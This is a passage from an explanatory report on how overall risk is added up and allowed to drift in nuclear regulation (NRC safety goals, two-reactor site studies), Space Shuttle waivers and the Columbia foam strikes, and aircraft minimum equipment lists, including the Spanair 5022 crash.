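|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Leaking pipe | 0.002 | 0.004 | 8 | 5% | 0.4 |
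| Loss of cooling water for equipment | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **40** | | **2.0** |

Each sequence is a different course of events, so analysts can add the frequencies without counting an accident twice. The total, the plant's *core damage frequency*, is 40 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), or once in 25,000 years.

The last two columns come from the assessment's second stage, in which analysts estimate whether the containment (the strong building around the reactor) would hold. In a *large early release*, radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated, and could quickly make them ill or kill them. Some assessments include a third stage to estimate radiation doses, deaths and economic costs.

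### Ranking the risks and choosing repairs

The rarest of the three initiating events accounts for half of the core damage frequency, though an owner who looked only at how often each event occurs would probably have worried more about loss of grid power. But loss of grid power accounts for 60% of the large early releases, so the ranking of the events depends on which total the owner wants to reduce.

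A total also lets the owner compare improvements to unrelated parts of the plant. Suppose a third diesel generator would cost $30 million and cut the chance of losing all the diesels from 0.3% to about 0.06%, which would reduce the core damage frequency by 9.5 in a million. (A fourth diesel would achieve very little, because bad fuel would account for four-fifths of the remaining chance.) For $2 million, the owner could instead connect a fire pump as an extra source of cooling water. If that halved the chance of the backup cooling failing, it would reduce the core damage frequency by 10 in a million.

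The fire pump is clearly the better buy for preventing core damage, but it would reduce large early releases by only 0.2 in a million, compared with 0.95 in a million for the diesel. An owner who chose the cheaper pump repair would protect the core just as well but leave the neighbours with more risk.

A limit on total risk that permits trades can also let one large risk use up most of the allowance. In 1985 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews safety questions for the NRC, supported the principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. If the objective for core damage is 100 in a million, the miniature plant meets it easily, but loss of grid power and loss of cooling water each exceed 10% of the objective.

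### The 1986 safety goals

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, two official inquiries told the NRC to state more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980, and the NRC tested a draft policy for two years before adopting a final version in 1986.

The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that from other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives measure whether plants meet these goals:

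- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

An NRC (2026) collection of comments and replies on a newer rule gives the corresponding yearly figures as 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. These imply background risks of 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer. Both objectives are close to the one in a million that Britain's HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

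Although one of the goals concerns society, both objectives measure the risk to an individual, so they don't reflect how many people live near a plant.

Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC usually uses two simpler figures: a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000. The miniature plant is within both.

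The core damage figure goes back to the advisory committee's 1980 proposal. The NRC left it out of the 1986 policy, but in 1990 the commissioners who head the agency called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". In the 1990s, NRC staff used existing plant assessments to calculate the release figure needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths. The release figure matches that objective if an average person within a mile has a 5% chance of dying promptly after a large early release, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

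The 1986 policy also suggested a guideline that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years, but it did not define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop.

### Why the goals are not licence limits

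American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC judges this case by case, and presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with NRC regulations. It uses the safety goals to check whether those regulations are strict enough. They probably are if plants that follow them generally meet the goals. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced various regulatory actions.

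The commissioners kept the goals out of licensing mainly because of uncertainty. In 1990 they said the plants assessed so far did better than the health objectives required, but the results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They also recognised that how well people run a plant is vital to its safety but can't be quantified in the same way. A binding limit would have given owners another reason to choose favourable assumptions.

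The goals still affect what the NRC can require. To order an improvement beyond adequate protection, the agency generally has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and be worth its cost. Cutting core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial. The miniature plant's total is less than half of that, so no improvement there could achieve a cut that large. The agency also uses the figures for core damage and large early releases when it reviews owners' requests to change their plants.

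### Adding good estimates to bad ones

The miniature plant's total of 40 in a million covers only faults that begin inside the plant's systems. If analysts add 50 in a million for fires and 20 in a million for earthquakes, the total rises to 110 in a million, just over the benchmark of 100.

The fire estimate may be high because the analysts assumed that any fire in a cable room destroys every cable. If a more detailed study reduced it to 10 in a million, the total would be 70, and the plant would meet the benchmark without any change to the plant itself. The cautious estimate also distorts the ranking, so the owner might spend money on fire protection when the extra cooling pump would do more good. The pump removes 10 in a million, which is 9% of the higher total but 14% of the lower one.

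The earthquake estimate has a different problem, which is that its average hides how uncertain it is. Suppose the analysts think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 2 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 182 in a million. The average is 20 in a million, although none of the analysts thinks that is the true figure. The NRC's policy is to use averages of this kind, which analysts can add even when the estimates are correlated. But an owner who sees only the total can't tell that most of the 20 comes from the 10% chance of the higher figure. In its guidelines, the NRC therefore tells staff to supplement the numbers with qualitative insights when estimates for external events are very uncertain.

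Differences between analysts can also be mistaken for differences between plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, gave the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Assessments originally put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced this to twice. An error of that size would be far larger than the effect of most repairs an owner might compare.

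The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a guide to these problems, *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), which covers adding risks across types of hazard, operating states and all the radioactive sources on a site. At a minimum, an owner should report each part of the total separately and say how cautious the estimate is. If a plant exceeds the benchmark because its fire study is crude, it needs a better study first and may not need new equipment.

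### Two reactors on one site

Core damage frequency applies to a single reactor. Six reactors that each just meet the benchmark would together average six damaged cores in 10,000 years. The figure for each reactor doesn't show whether those accidents would happen separately or together. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

NRC researchers have since studied an American site with two nearly identical reactors, as it was in 2012. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) estimates each reactor's core damage frequency at 12.5 in 100,000 per year of operation, and the frequency of damage to both at once at 1.3 in 100,000. If the reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be about 1.6 in 100 million, roughly 800 times lower than the study's estimate.

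Doubling the figure for one reactor gives an average of 25 damaged cores in 100,000 years, but because some accidents damage both cores, there are on average 23.7 accidents in that time. The difference is small, but the doubled figure does not show the accidents that damage both cores, which would strain the site's emergency crews most.

To find the frequency of double accidents, Cooper and Kuritzky used guides from the IAEA and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, to look for links between the reactors. They then took the combinations of failures that could damage one reactor, kept those that began with an event affecting both, and multiplied each frequency by the chance that the other reactor would be damaged too. That chance is roughly

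c + p − cp

where *c* is the chance that the same failure also strikes the second reactor, and *p* is the chance that the second reactor suffers core damage independently. For most equipment failures with a common cause, they set *c* at 0.2. If *p* is 0.001, the result is 0.2008, so nearly all of it comes from the chosen value of *c*. They had to choose cautious, generic values because operating records contain few failures of this kind.

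The table compares some of the events. The chances of damage to both reactors are calculated from the frequencies Cooper and Kuritzky reported. Earthquake strength is the peak ground acceleration, as a multiple of gravity (*g*).

| Event affecting both reactors | How often | Chance that it damages both cores | Share of all double accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss caused by the grid | Once in 160 years | 1 in 6,000 | 8% |
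| Loss of cooling water for equipment | Once in 29,000 years | 1 in 11 | 25% |
| Earthquake of 0.3–0.5 g | Once in 4,600 years | 1 in 1,800 | 1% |
| Earthquake of 0.7–0.9 g | Once in 75,000 years | 1 in 7 | 14% |
| Earthquake of 1.1–1.5 g | Once in 520,000 years | 9 in 10 | 13% |

Earthquakes of all sizes account for 53% of the double accidents. The researchers assumed that an earthquake that broke something in one reactor would, in many cases, break the same thing in the other. This assumption is cautious, but their preliminary calculations suggested that a more elaborate analysis would barely change the result. In the strongest earthquakes, a second reactor of the same design offers almost no independent protection.

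Earthquakes can also damage the pools that hold used fuel. In a companion paper, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined an earthquake of 1.1–1.5 g that leads to releases from both reactors and the pools, and estimated its frequency at 3 in 100 million a year. Operators would have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start cooling the reactor containments. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water supplies and people. Analysts who assess each reactor and pool separately, assuming each time that the crew is available, count the same crew several times.

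### Scenarios that count as zero

As in a hazard log, a scenario that analysts leave out adds nothing to the calculated total. At the two-reactor site, internal faults and floods accounted for 43% of the frequency of releases from one reactor at power. Fires, earthquakes and high winds accounted for the other 57%, so an assessment limited to internal faults would have missed more than half of the total.

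Analysts can also miss risks by looking only at a reactor at full power. At the same site, internal faults during shutdown or at low power would lead to an estimated 4.7 releases per 100,000 years, compared with 6.9 for internal faults and floods at power. The shutdown and low-power contribution is large given that the reactor is available to generate power about 93% of the time, and it doesn't include fires or earthquakes.

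Combinations are even easier to miss. EPRI (2025) reviewed experience with fires and floods and found that assessments rarely mention combinations that affect several reactors. The NRC's draft goals in 1983 excluded sabotage because the agency had no basis for measuring the risk. Its objectives also cover only deaths, so an accident that killed nobody but made a region uninhabitable would not count against them. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changing how its rules treat economic losses, but in 2013 the commissioners approved only updates to the guidance on costs and benefits.

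EPRI (2026) treats completeness as "an issue to address, not an impediment to move forward". That is reasonable when an owner is comparing two pumps, since a missing earthquake study may affect both options equally, but it is a poor defence of a claim that total risk meets a goal, because the missing risk could be larger than the margin below the goal.

Even the two-reactor study did not calculate a total risk for the site. Cooper and colleagues lacked some of the inputs, such as those for accidents involving one reactor and both pools, and thought a total would provide no new insights. That may be true for engineers looking for weak points, but people living nearby are exposed to the risk from the whole site.

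The published figures do allow a rough estimate of their risk. One reactor at power gives an average person within ten miles a yearly risk of fatal cancer of 6.4 in 100 million. The total for the site is about 15 in 100 million after allowing for the time a reactor spends at power, adding internal faults during shutdown, doubling for two reactors and adding the pools. That is less than a tenth of the NRC's objective. It leaves out fires and earthquakes during shutdown, but these would have to add more than ten times as much risk as everything else combined for the total to reach the objective. Yet each reactor's core damage frequency was above the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. At this site, at least, the benchmark was far stricter than the cancer objective it is meant to support. The estimates also leave out later improvements, such as portable emergency equipment and better pump seals, which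 would cut releases from one reactor by more than a third.

### The goals in 2025 and 2026

When the NRC published its history in August 2025, it had not changed its safety goal policy since 1986. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes how the agency is now rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order. Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to Britain's ALARP.

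The proposal would keep the existing dose limits but remove the general duty to reduce doses further below them. It would also keep what the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the linear dose-response model. Under this model, each extra unit of radiation adds the same cancer risk however small the dose, which lets analysts add up many small doses.

A new licensing rule called Part 53 deals with total risk more directly. It took effect on April 29, 2026, as an optional route for new reactors, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC, but the rule gives no number for those objectives.

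Some commenters wanted one. Others wanted to move the whole requirement into guidance, which is easier to adapt to different designs. The NRC rejected both requests. It accepts the 1986 health objectives as one way to comply, but lets applicants propose other measures and plans to publish a guide on how to do so. It maintains that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'". *Part 53*, an analysis from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that otherwise sees the rule as an improvement, objects that applicants still have no clear standard for acceptable safety.

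The NRC has a good reason not to require a core damage figure, because "core damage" may have no useful meaning for some new reactors that use molten salt. That reason doesn't extend to the health objectives, which apply to any reactor that could release radiation. But making them mandatory would have turned a goal into a licence limit based on the most uncertain stage of the assessment. The drawback of the NRC's flexibility is that totals may no longer be comparable. If two companies build different reactors on one site and choose different measures, each could meet its own approved objective, but nobody could add the two figures together.

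## Waivers and small changes that accumulate over time

A calculated total risk applies to a plant or vehicle as it was when analysts assessed it. Afterwards the owner replaces parts, relaxes tests and accepts defects, and each decision changes the risk. Organisations often compare a proposed change with the current system, so any risk added by one approved change becomes part of the baseline for the next.

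Suppose a programme approves any change that raises its current total risk by no more than 5%. Twenty such changes, all within the rule, can multiply the original risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The permitted increase also grows with the total, so the twentieth change can add 13% of the original risk, while the first could add only 5%. Risk can accumulate in the same way wherever people compare a new version only with the previous one, as AI developers sometimes do with their models.

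### Three thousand waivers on the Space Shuttle

NASA kept a list of critical Shuttle components. The most serious category was for components whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. When engineers could not redesign or replace one of these components, NASA granted a *waiver*, which allowed the Shuttle to fly with it.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back from orbit, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's Critical Items List for the shuttle then had 5,396 entries, 4,222 of them in the most serious category. About three-quarters of those 4,222 entries (3,233) had waivers. More than 36% of these waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

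Many of the waivers were probably reasonable. A member of the board told TIME in 2003 that a lot of them were legitimate and that every launch would have some. But nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing the total risk. Since 2001 NASA had not required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the Shuttle as a whole, so Boeing analysed one subsystem at a time. In 1988, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, a committee had warned that waiver decisions were subjective and that the arguments for keeping a design seemed biased towards proving it safe.

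### What a total would have revealed

In 2011 Teri Hamlin and colleagues used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. Their study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this estimate with earlier predictions. It also recalculates the estimate as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened, by giving debris strikes and booster failures the much lower probabilities estimated for the Shuttle late in its life. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would imply if the risk had stayed the same for the 25 flights up to and including the loss of Challenger.

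| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% to 2% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| Retrospective, without the lessons of the two accidents | 1 in 42 | 45% |
| Retrospective, with all the lessons | 1 in 12 | 89% |

The table shows two kinds of error. Adding up the hazards that engineers understood would have given a total risk of about 1 in 42, at least 24 times the risk in the Wiggins analysis. That total alone might have changed what NASA told astronauts or how often it flew. But about 70% of the estimated risk on the first flight came from the two hazards that engineers had misjudged, and adding up the list would not have revealed that risk.

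The figure of 1 in 42 still relies on hindsight about every other hazard, so engineers in 1981 might well have calculated a lower risk. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, told Florida Today, in a report reposted on collectSPACE, that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That is fair for the full 1 in 12, but the Weatherwax analysis shows that an analyst could get much closer to it than 1 in 1,000.

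New rockets tend to fail more often than analysts predict. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely attribute this to risk models that describe a vehicle after testing and flights have exposed many of its early faults.

### How NASA came to accept the foam

NASA knew that foam coming off a shuttle's external tank was a hazard. It had a report on debris strikes, and the heat shield was on its critical items list. A few months before Columbia's last flight, foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of that shuttle's boosters. At the review before the next launch, managers justified flying by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. That flight succeeded, and the review for Columbia did not discuss the booster strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers and engineers had come to treat foam strikes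 as normal.

Each safe landing was weak evidence for accepting the next strike, though it seemed reassuring. If each strike had a 5% chance of destroying the orbiter (an invented figure), ten strikes in a row would still do no fatal damage about 60% of the time.

A change to the foam had also made the problem worse. NASA stopped applying the foam with Freon in the late 1990s to comply with a federal directive. Debris strikes unexpectedly increased, and the retrospective study estimated that the change raised the total risk of losing the crew by about 80%. A limit on approved risk increases would not have stopped the change, because nobody thought it increased the risk. A complete count of strikes might have revealed the problem, but NASA's problem database included only those that officials had formally declared anomalies.

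The number of waivers would have been a poor guide to the total risk. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a Space.com article, reports that Columbia launched with twice as many waivers for critical systems as Challenger. But the retrospective study found that redesigns after Challenger had cut the total risk by about 40%. Combined with the 80% increase from the foam, these redesigns would have left the risk only 8% higher than before Challenger (0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08), and other improvements had reduced it further. The Shuttle is therefore a clear example of a programme that accepted thousands of risks without calculating their total, but it is weaker evidence that the waivers themselves made flights steadily more dangerous.

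### A crew-loss limit with room for the unknown

NASA now requires the total probability of losing a crew to stay below a threshold for the whole spacecraft, so each accepted defect uses up part of a fixed allowance.

The Shuttle's history suggests that the calculated total should be well below the threshold, and Benjamin and colleagues propose a margin for risks that engineers don't know about or have underestimated. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 200 (an invented figure). If experience suggests that a new design's true risk is five times the calculated risk, the calculated total must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

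They estimate that the true risk was about five times the known risk just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times before the 87th Shuttle flight. Early in their histories, the ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and three for the American Atlas. The ratio was about one for the Delta, because its designers started from an existing rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. In the early years of all these programmes, the total risk of a loss halved roughly every 40 flights as engineers fixed the faults that flights had exposed.

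The margin is crude because it is based on so few vehicles, and a contractor will want its new design to be grouped with the Delta rather than the Soyuz. But leaving the margin out means assuming that the engineers have missed nothing.

### How the NRC limits increases in risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had guidelines for accumulated changes since 1998, when it first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current version, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies when a plant's owner uses a risk assessment to support a change that needs the NRC's approval, such as testing valves less often.

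The guide divides increases in core damage frequency into three regions. Whether the NRC will consider an increase depends on its size and, in the middle region, on the plant's existing total. The table gives the figures per million reactor-years, so the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 becomes 100.

| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Total below 100 | Total above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, very small | Less than 1 | Considered | Considered, but an owner far above 100 should look for ways to reduce the risk |
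| II, small | 1 to 10 | Considered | Not considered |
| I | More than 10 | Not normally considered | Not normally considered |

The owner doesn't have to calculate the plant's total if the increase is very small. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, and a change has to meet both sets. It must also preserve the plant's safety margins and its layers of protection. The NRC describes the boundaries between the regions as deliberately blurry, and its reviewers examine a request more closely as it approaches a boundary.

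Suppose an owner wants to make ten changes, each of which would raise the core damage frequency by 9 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.9 in a million. Each falls in Region III, but a single change that added as much as all ten, 9 × 10⁻⁶ or 9 in a million, would fall in Region II. For a plant with a total of 40 in a million this makes little difference, because the new total of 49 is still less than half the benchmark. But the miniature plant in the previous section had a total of 110 in a million once its analysts included fires and earthquakes. The NRC would not consider a single increase of 9 in a million at that plant. It could consider the ten changes one at a time, unless it judged 110 to be "considerably higher" than 100. If it approved all ten, the total would rise to 119.

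The guide deals with this through record-keeping. Owners should use a risk model that includes the effects of earlier changes. If the model is out of date, they should list every change they have submitted for approval that it omits, with the calculated risk increase from each. An owner whose figures approach the limits should also report the cumulative impact of past changes and the trend. The NRC wants evidence that risk assessment "is not just used to systematically increase risk". Its reviewers can therefore see the ten changes as a series and object to them, although the guide sets no numerical limit on the sum of very small increases.

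If the owner combines the ten changes in a single request, the NRC compares their sum with the limits. The owner can include improvements to offset the increases, but shouldn't accept more risk from relatively likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

### Letting owners approve their own changes

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a fixed ceiling for another group of changes, those that owners can make without its approval. A change could add no more than 0.5 in a million to a plant's core damage frequency, and the cumulative figure would have to stay below 100 in a million, with corresponding limits for large early releases (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 2026).

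This is stricter than Regulatory Guide 1.174 for a plant already above the benchmark, because such a plant could not use the new route at all. But a plant at 40 in a million could make almost 120 changes of nearly the maximum size before it reached the ceiling. The miniature plant's owner could also gain room for about 60 such changes just by replacing the crude fire study, which would lower the estimated total to 70 in a million. The better estimate may well be right, but each change that used this room would increase the plant's real risk.

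The committee supports the proposal, but points out that the draft guidance gives owners little help in judging whether a change preserves enough safety margin and layers of protection. NRC staff currently check those judgements when they review requests. The committee wants the NRC to concentrate on those judgements in its first audits of changes that owners have approved themselves.

Public comments on the proposal closed on August 31 (NRC slides, 2026). The NRC had not finalized it by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

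### Ways to stop the drift, and their costs

A programme can compare every change with a *fixed baseline*, such as the design that officials first approved, instead of the latest version, so that small increases in risk don't become part of the baseline. But analysts have to recalculate the baseline whenever their methods improve, or they will mistake a better estimate for a change in risk. A fixed baseline also allows later increases in risk to cancel out earlier improvements. For example, the foam change would have looked very small if it had been compared with the risk of the Shuttle before the Challenger accident. The programme can prevent this by lowering the baseline after each major improvement, though managers may then hesitate to make improvements that reduce how much risk they can add later.

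With a *running total*, the programme adds up the increases since a given date and compares the sum with a limit. This would catch the ten changes of 0.9 in a million. But it requires an estimate of the increase from every change and an up-to-date risk model. The NRC acknowledges that some effects are hard to model, including how changes can make each other worse, so a sum of separate increases can still be too low.

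*Expiry dates* force someone to review each waiver again. If the Shuttle's 3,233 waivers had each expired after five years, NASA would have had to renew or reject about 650 a year, or more than twelve a week. At that rate, officials might well have signed renewals as routinely as they signed the originals. They could also have renewed every waiver for good reasons without noticing that the total risk was too high.

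A *periodic review of all waivers together* lets one group notice when several defects affect the same system and decide which to fix first. It takes a lot of senior engineers' time, and risks can build up between reviews. NASA cleared out many of the Shuttle's waivers after the Columbia accident. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that removing the clutter would keep managers focused on "our real problems". But deleting an obsolete waiver doesn't make the vehicle safer, so the number removed is a poor measure of how much the risk has fallen.

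A running total with a fixed ceiling is probably best for changes whose added risk analysts can estimate, and a joint review for those they can't quantify. Both methods depend on someone noticing when a change has unexpected effects. In its guide, the NRC therefore asks owners to monitor equipment after a change and check that it performs as the risk assessment assumed. For the Shuttle, that would have meant counting every debris strike before and after NASA changed how it applied the foam.

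## Combinations of acceptable faults: aircraft dispatch and plant maintenance

Adding up separate increases in risk gives the right total only if one fault doesn't change how much harm another can do, and often it does. An aircraft or a power plant can operate safely for a few days with either of two parts broken, yet be in serious danger if both are broken at once, because each fault was acceptable only while the other part worked.

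Suppose a dangerous event begins on an aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and two independent backups each fail to stop it 1 time in 100. A crash follows only if both fail, so its rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. The rate rises to 10⁻⁷ per hour with one backup out of service and to 10⁻⁵ with both out.

Losing either backup alone adds about 10⁻⁷. The two increases sum to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but losing both backups adds 50 times that. Better backups make this ratio larger. If each failed only 1 time in 1,000, losing both would add 500 times the sum, even though losing one would look less serious than before.

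The risk also depends on how long the faults overlap. The table assumes that each backup is out of service for 1% of flight hours, independently of the other.

| State of the aircraft | Crash rate per hour | Share of flight hours | Contribution to the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both backups working | 10⁻⁹ | 98.01% | 0.98 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One out | 10⁻⁷ | 1.98% | 1.98 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Both out | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
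| **Average** | | | **3.96 × 10⁻⁹** |

The aircraft spends one hour in 10,000 with both backups out, and a quarter of its total risk falls in that hour. Passengers on board during that hour face 10,000 times the risk of those on a fully working aircraft.

### Permission to fly with a broken part

Most flights don't need all the equipment on the aircraft. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the examples of de-icing equipment on a flight that stays out of icing conditions, and a landing light on an aircraft that won't fly at night. A *minimum equipment list* names the items that may be broken at takeoff and sets conditions for flying without them. Any other item that affects airworthiness has to work. The regulator approves a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline then writes its own version, which must be at least as strict.

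The list also sets a deadline for each repair. Under the FAA's system, a category B item must be fixed within 3 days, category C within 10 and category D within 120, not counting the day someone finds the fault. Category A items have individual deadlines. An airline with the usual authorisation can extend a B or C deadline once, by up to its original length, if it tells the FAA within 24 hours. A category C item can therefore go unrepaired for 20 days.

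Before an item can go on the master list in Europe, EASA requires the manufacturer to assess the worst failure that could happen while that item is already broken. EASA normally refuses the entry if this second failure would leave the aircraft in a hazardous or catastrophic condition. For example, on some aircraft only the number one radio works after a complete electrical failure. That radio can't be on the list, although the number two radio can.

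EASA accepts some exceptions based on a calculation. While the item is broken, the manufacturer should aim for a probability of no more than 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition, which is ten times the usual limit. For "a limited number of items", the manufacturer can go up to 10⁻⁷, but must then calculate a maximum time for flying with the item broken. At 10⁻⁷, the fleet may spend no more than 1% of its flight hours with the item broken, which adds at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to the average rate.

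The example with one backup out of service is exactly at this ceiling. If the backup breaks about once in 10,000 flight hours, the airline has roughly 100 flight hours to repair it. An aircraft that flies 12 hours a day would pass 100 hours before the tenth day, so the manufacturer would have to put the backup in the three-day repair category.

This allowance applies to each item separately, so the permitted risks can add up, as they can under a limit on single hazards. If ten items affected the same catastrophic condition and each used its full allowance, the average rate would rise by 10⁻⁸, even if no two were ever broken at the same time. EASA's "limited number" is presumably meant to prevent this, but EASA doesn't specify the number in its guidance.

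### Several broken items at once

*Minimum Equipment List (MEL)* quotes the international definition of a master list from the aviation treaty's annex on aircraft operation. The definition covers items that "individually" may be out of service. A list of 200 items would contain 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review by hand.

EASA's one firm rule about combinations is that an airline can't use two entries at once if one of the items makes it safe to fly without the other. In the example, if the entry for the first backup requires the second to be working, the two can't be out together. Beyond that, the manufacturer has to take cumulative effects into account "as far as practicable". In its model preamble for master lists, EASA concedes that the list is unlikely to cover every combination, so it tells airlines to consider how the broken items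 affect each other and the crew's workload.

The FAA covers combinations of broken items in a single short paragraph. It advises airline staff to be aware of how several broken items can affect safety, including what would happen if something else failed during the flight. The paragraph doesn't explain how to work this out or set a maximum number of items. Elsewhere, the FAA asks airlines to have supervisors review how many deferred repairs each aircraft has. That should at least draw attention to a neglected aircraft, but the count doesn't measure risk, since two broken backups matter more than ten broken reading lights.

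Several people share the decision. The FAA holds the airline, the pilot in command and, for scheduled airlines, the dispatcher responsible for making sure the aircraft is fit to fly. EASA requires the crew to accept the aircraft before it flies with anything inoperative.

Assessing entries one at a time can miss combined effects such as workload. An entry may be acceptable because a pilot can do by hand what the broken item did automatically, but five such entries give the same two pilots five extra jobs, perhaps all during the approach. EASA also warns that a fault with only minor effects when it happens in flight can become more serious if a crew has to work around it for several flights in a row.

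### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 airliner crashed just after takeoff from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The main account is *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, the final report that Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, approved in 2011.

The crew had already taxied out once that afternoon and turned back because an air temperature probe's reading had climbed to 104 °C. The probe's heater should run only in flight. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a mechanic confirmed the fault, looked up probe heating in the minimum equipment list and opened the circuit breaker for the heater. The aircraft could then leave with the heater disconnected.

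On the second attempt the pilots didn't extend the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. CIAIAC found that they had missed this at several points in their checklists. A takeoff warning should have sounded but didn't. The aircraft stalled almost as soon as it left the ground, and the pilots' response made the stall worse.

The two equipment faults may have had the same cause. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, a summary of the investigation, explains that the heater and the takeoff warning both depended on a relay that signals whether the aircraft is on the ground. The heater is meant to work only in the air and the warning only on the ground. If the relay wrongly signalled that the aircraft was flying, it would have switched the heater on and the warning off. Investigators found many earlier cases in the world fleet in which the takeoff warning was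 silent and the probe heating had a similar fault.

That makes the relay a plausible explanation, but CIAIAC could not confirm it. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people* quotes the provisional report as saying only that both faults "could be related to a possible malfunction" of the relay. Investigators analysed the recovered relay three times between June 2009 and March 2011 and considered other ways the warning could have failed, but concluded that the reason "could not be reliably established".

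If the relay was faulty, the mechanic removed a symptom and left the fault in place. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* also reports that Spanair applied the minimum equipment list incorrectly when it released the aircraft. A heater that won't switch on is usually a local problem, but one that runs on the ground may be receiving a false signal that also reaches other equipment. Opening the heater's circuit breaker doesn't show what else is receiving that signal.

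EASA's rule against combining certain entries wouldn't have helped, because Spanair knew about only one broken item. Lacagnina (2012) notes that the pilots taxied out again after an hour's delay, and CIAIAC lists their poor coordination as a contributing factor because it failed to prevent mistakes when their preparations were interrupted. The heater fault had caused the interruption, so it may have contributed to the accident even if the relay was working.

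### Faults that stay hidden

Engineers call a fault *latent* if nobody detects it when it happens. A warning system can easily have one, because a broken warning system is silent, just as a working one is when nothing is wrong. A latent fault can leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster for months while everyone treats the aircraft as fully working.

The FAA addressed this in its 2024 rule on system safety. The agency acknowledged that its earlier rules allowed it to certify an aircraft with this weakness, and that poor control of latent faults had contributed to accidents and incidents.

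The new requirement, 14 CFR 25.1309(b)(5), covers any catastrophic condition that takes two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

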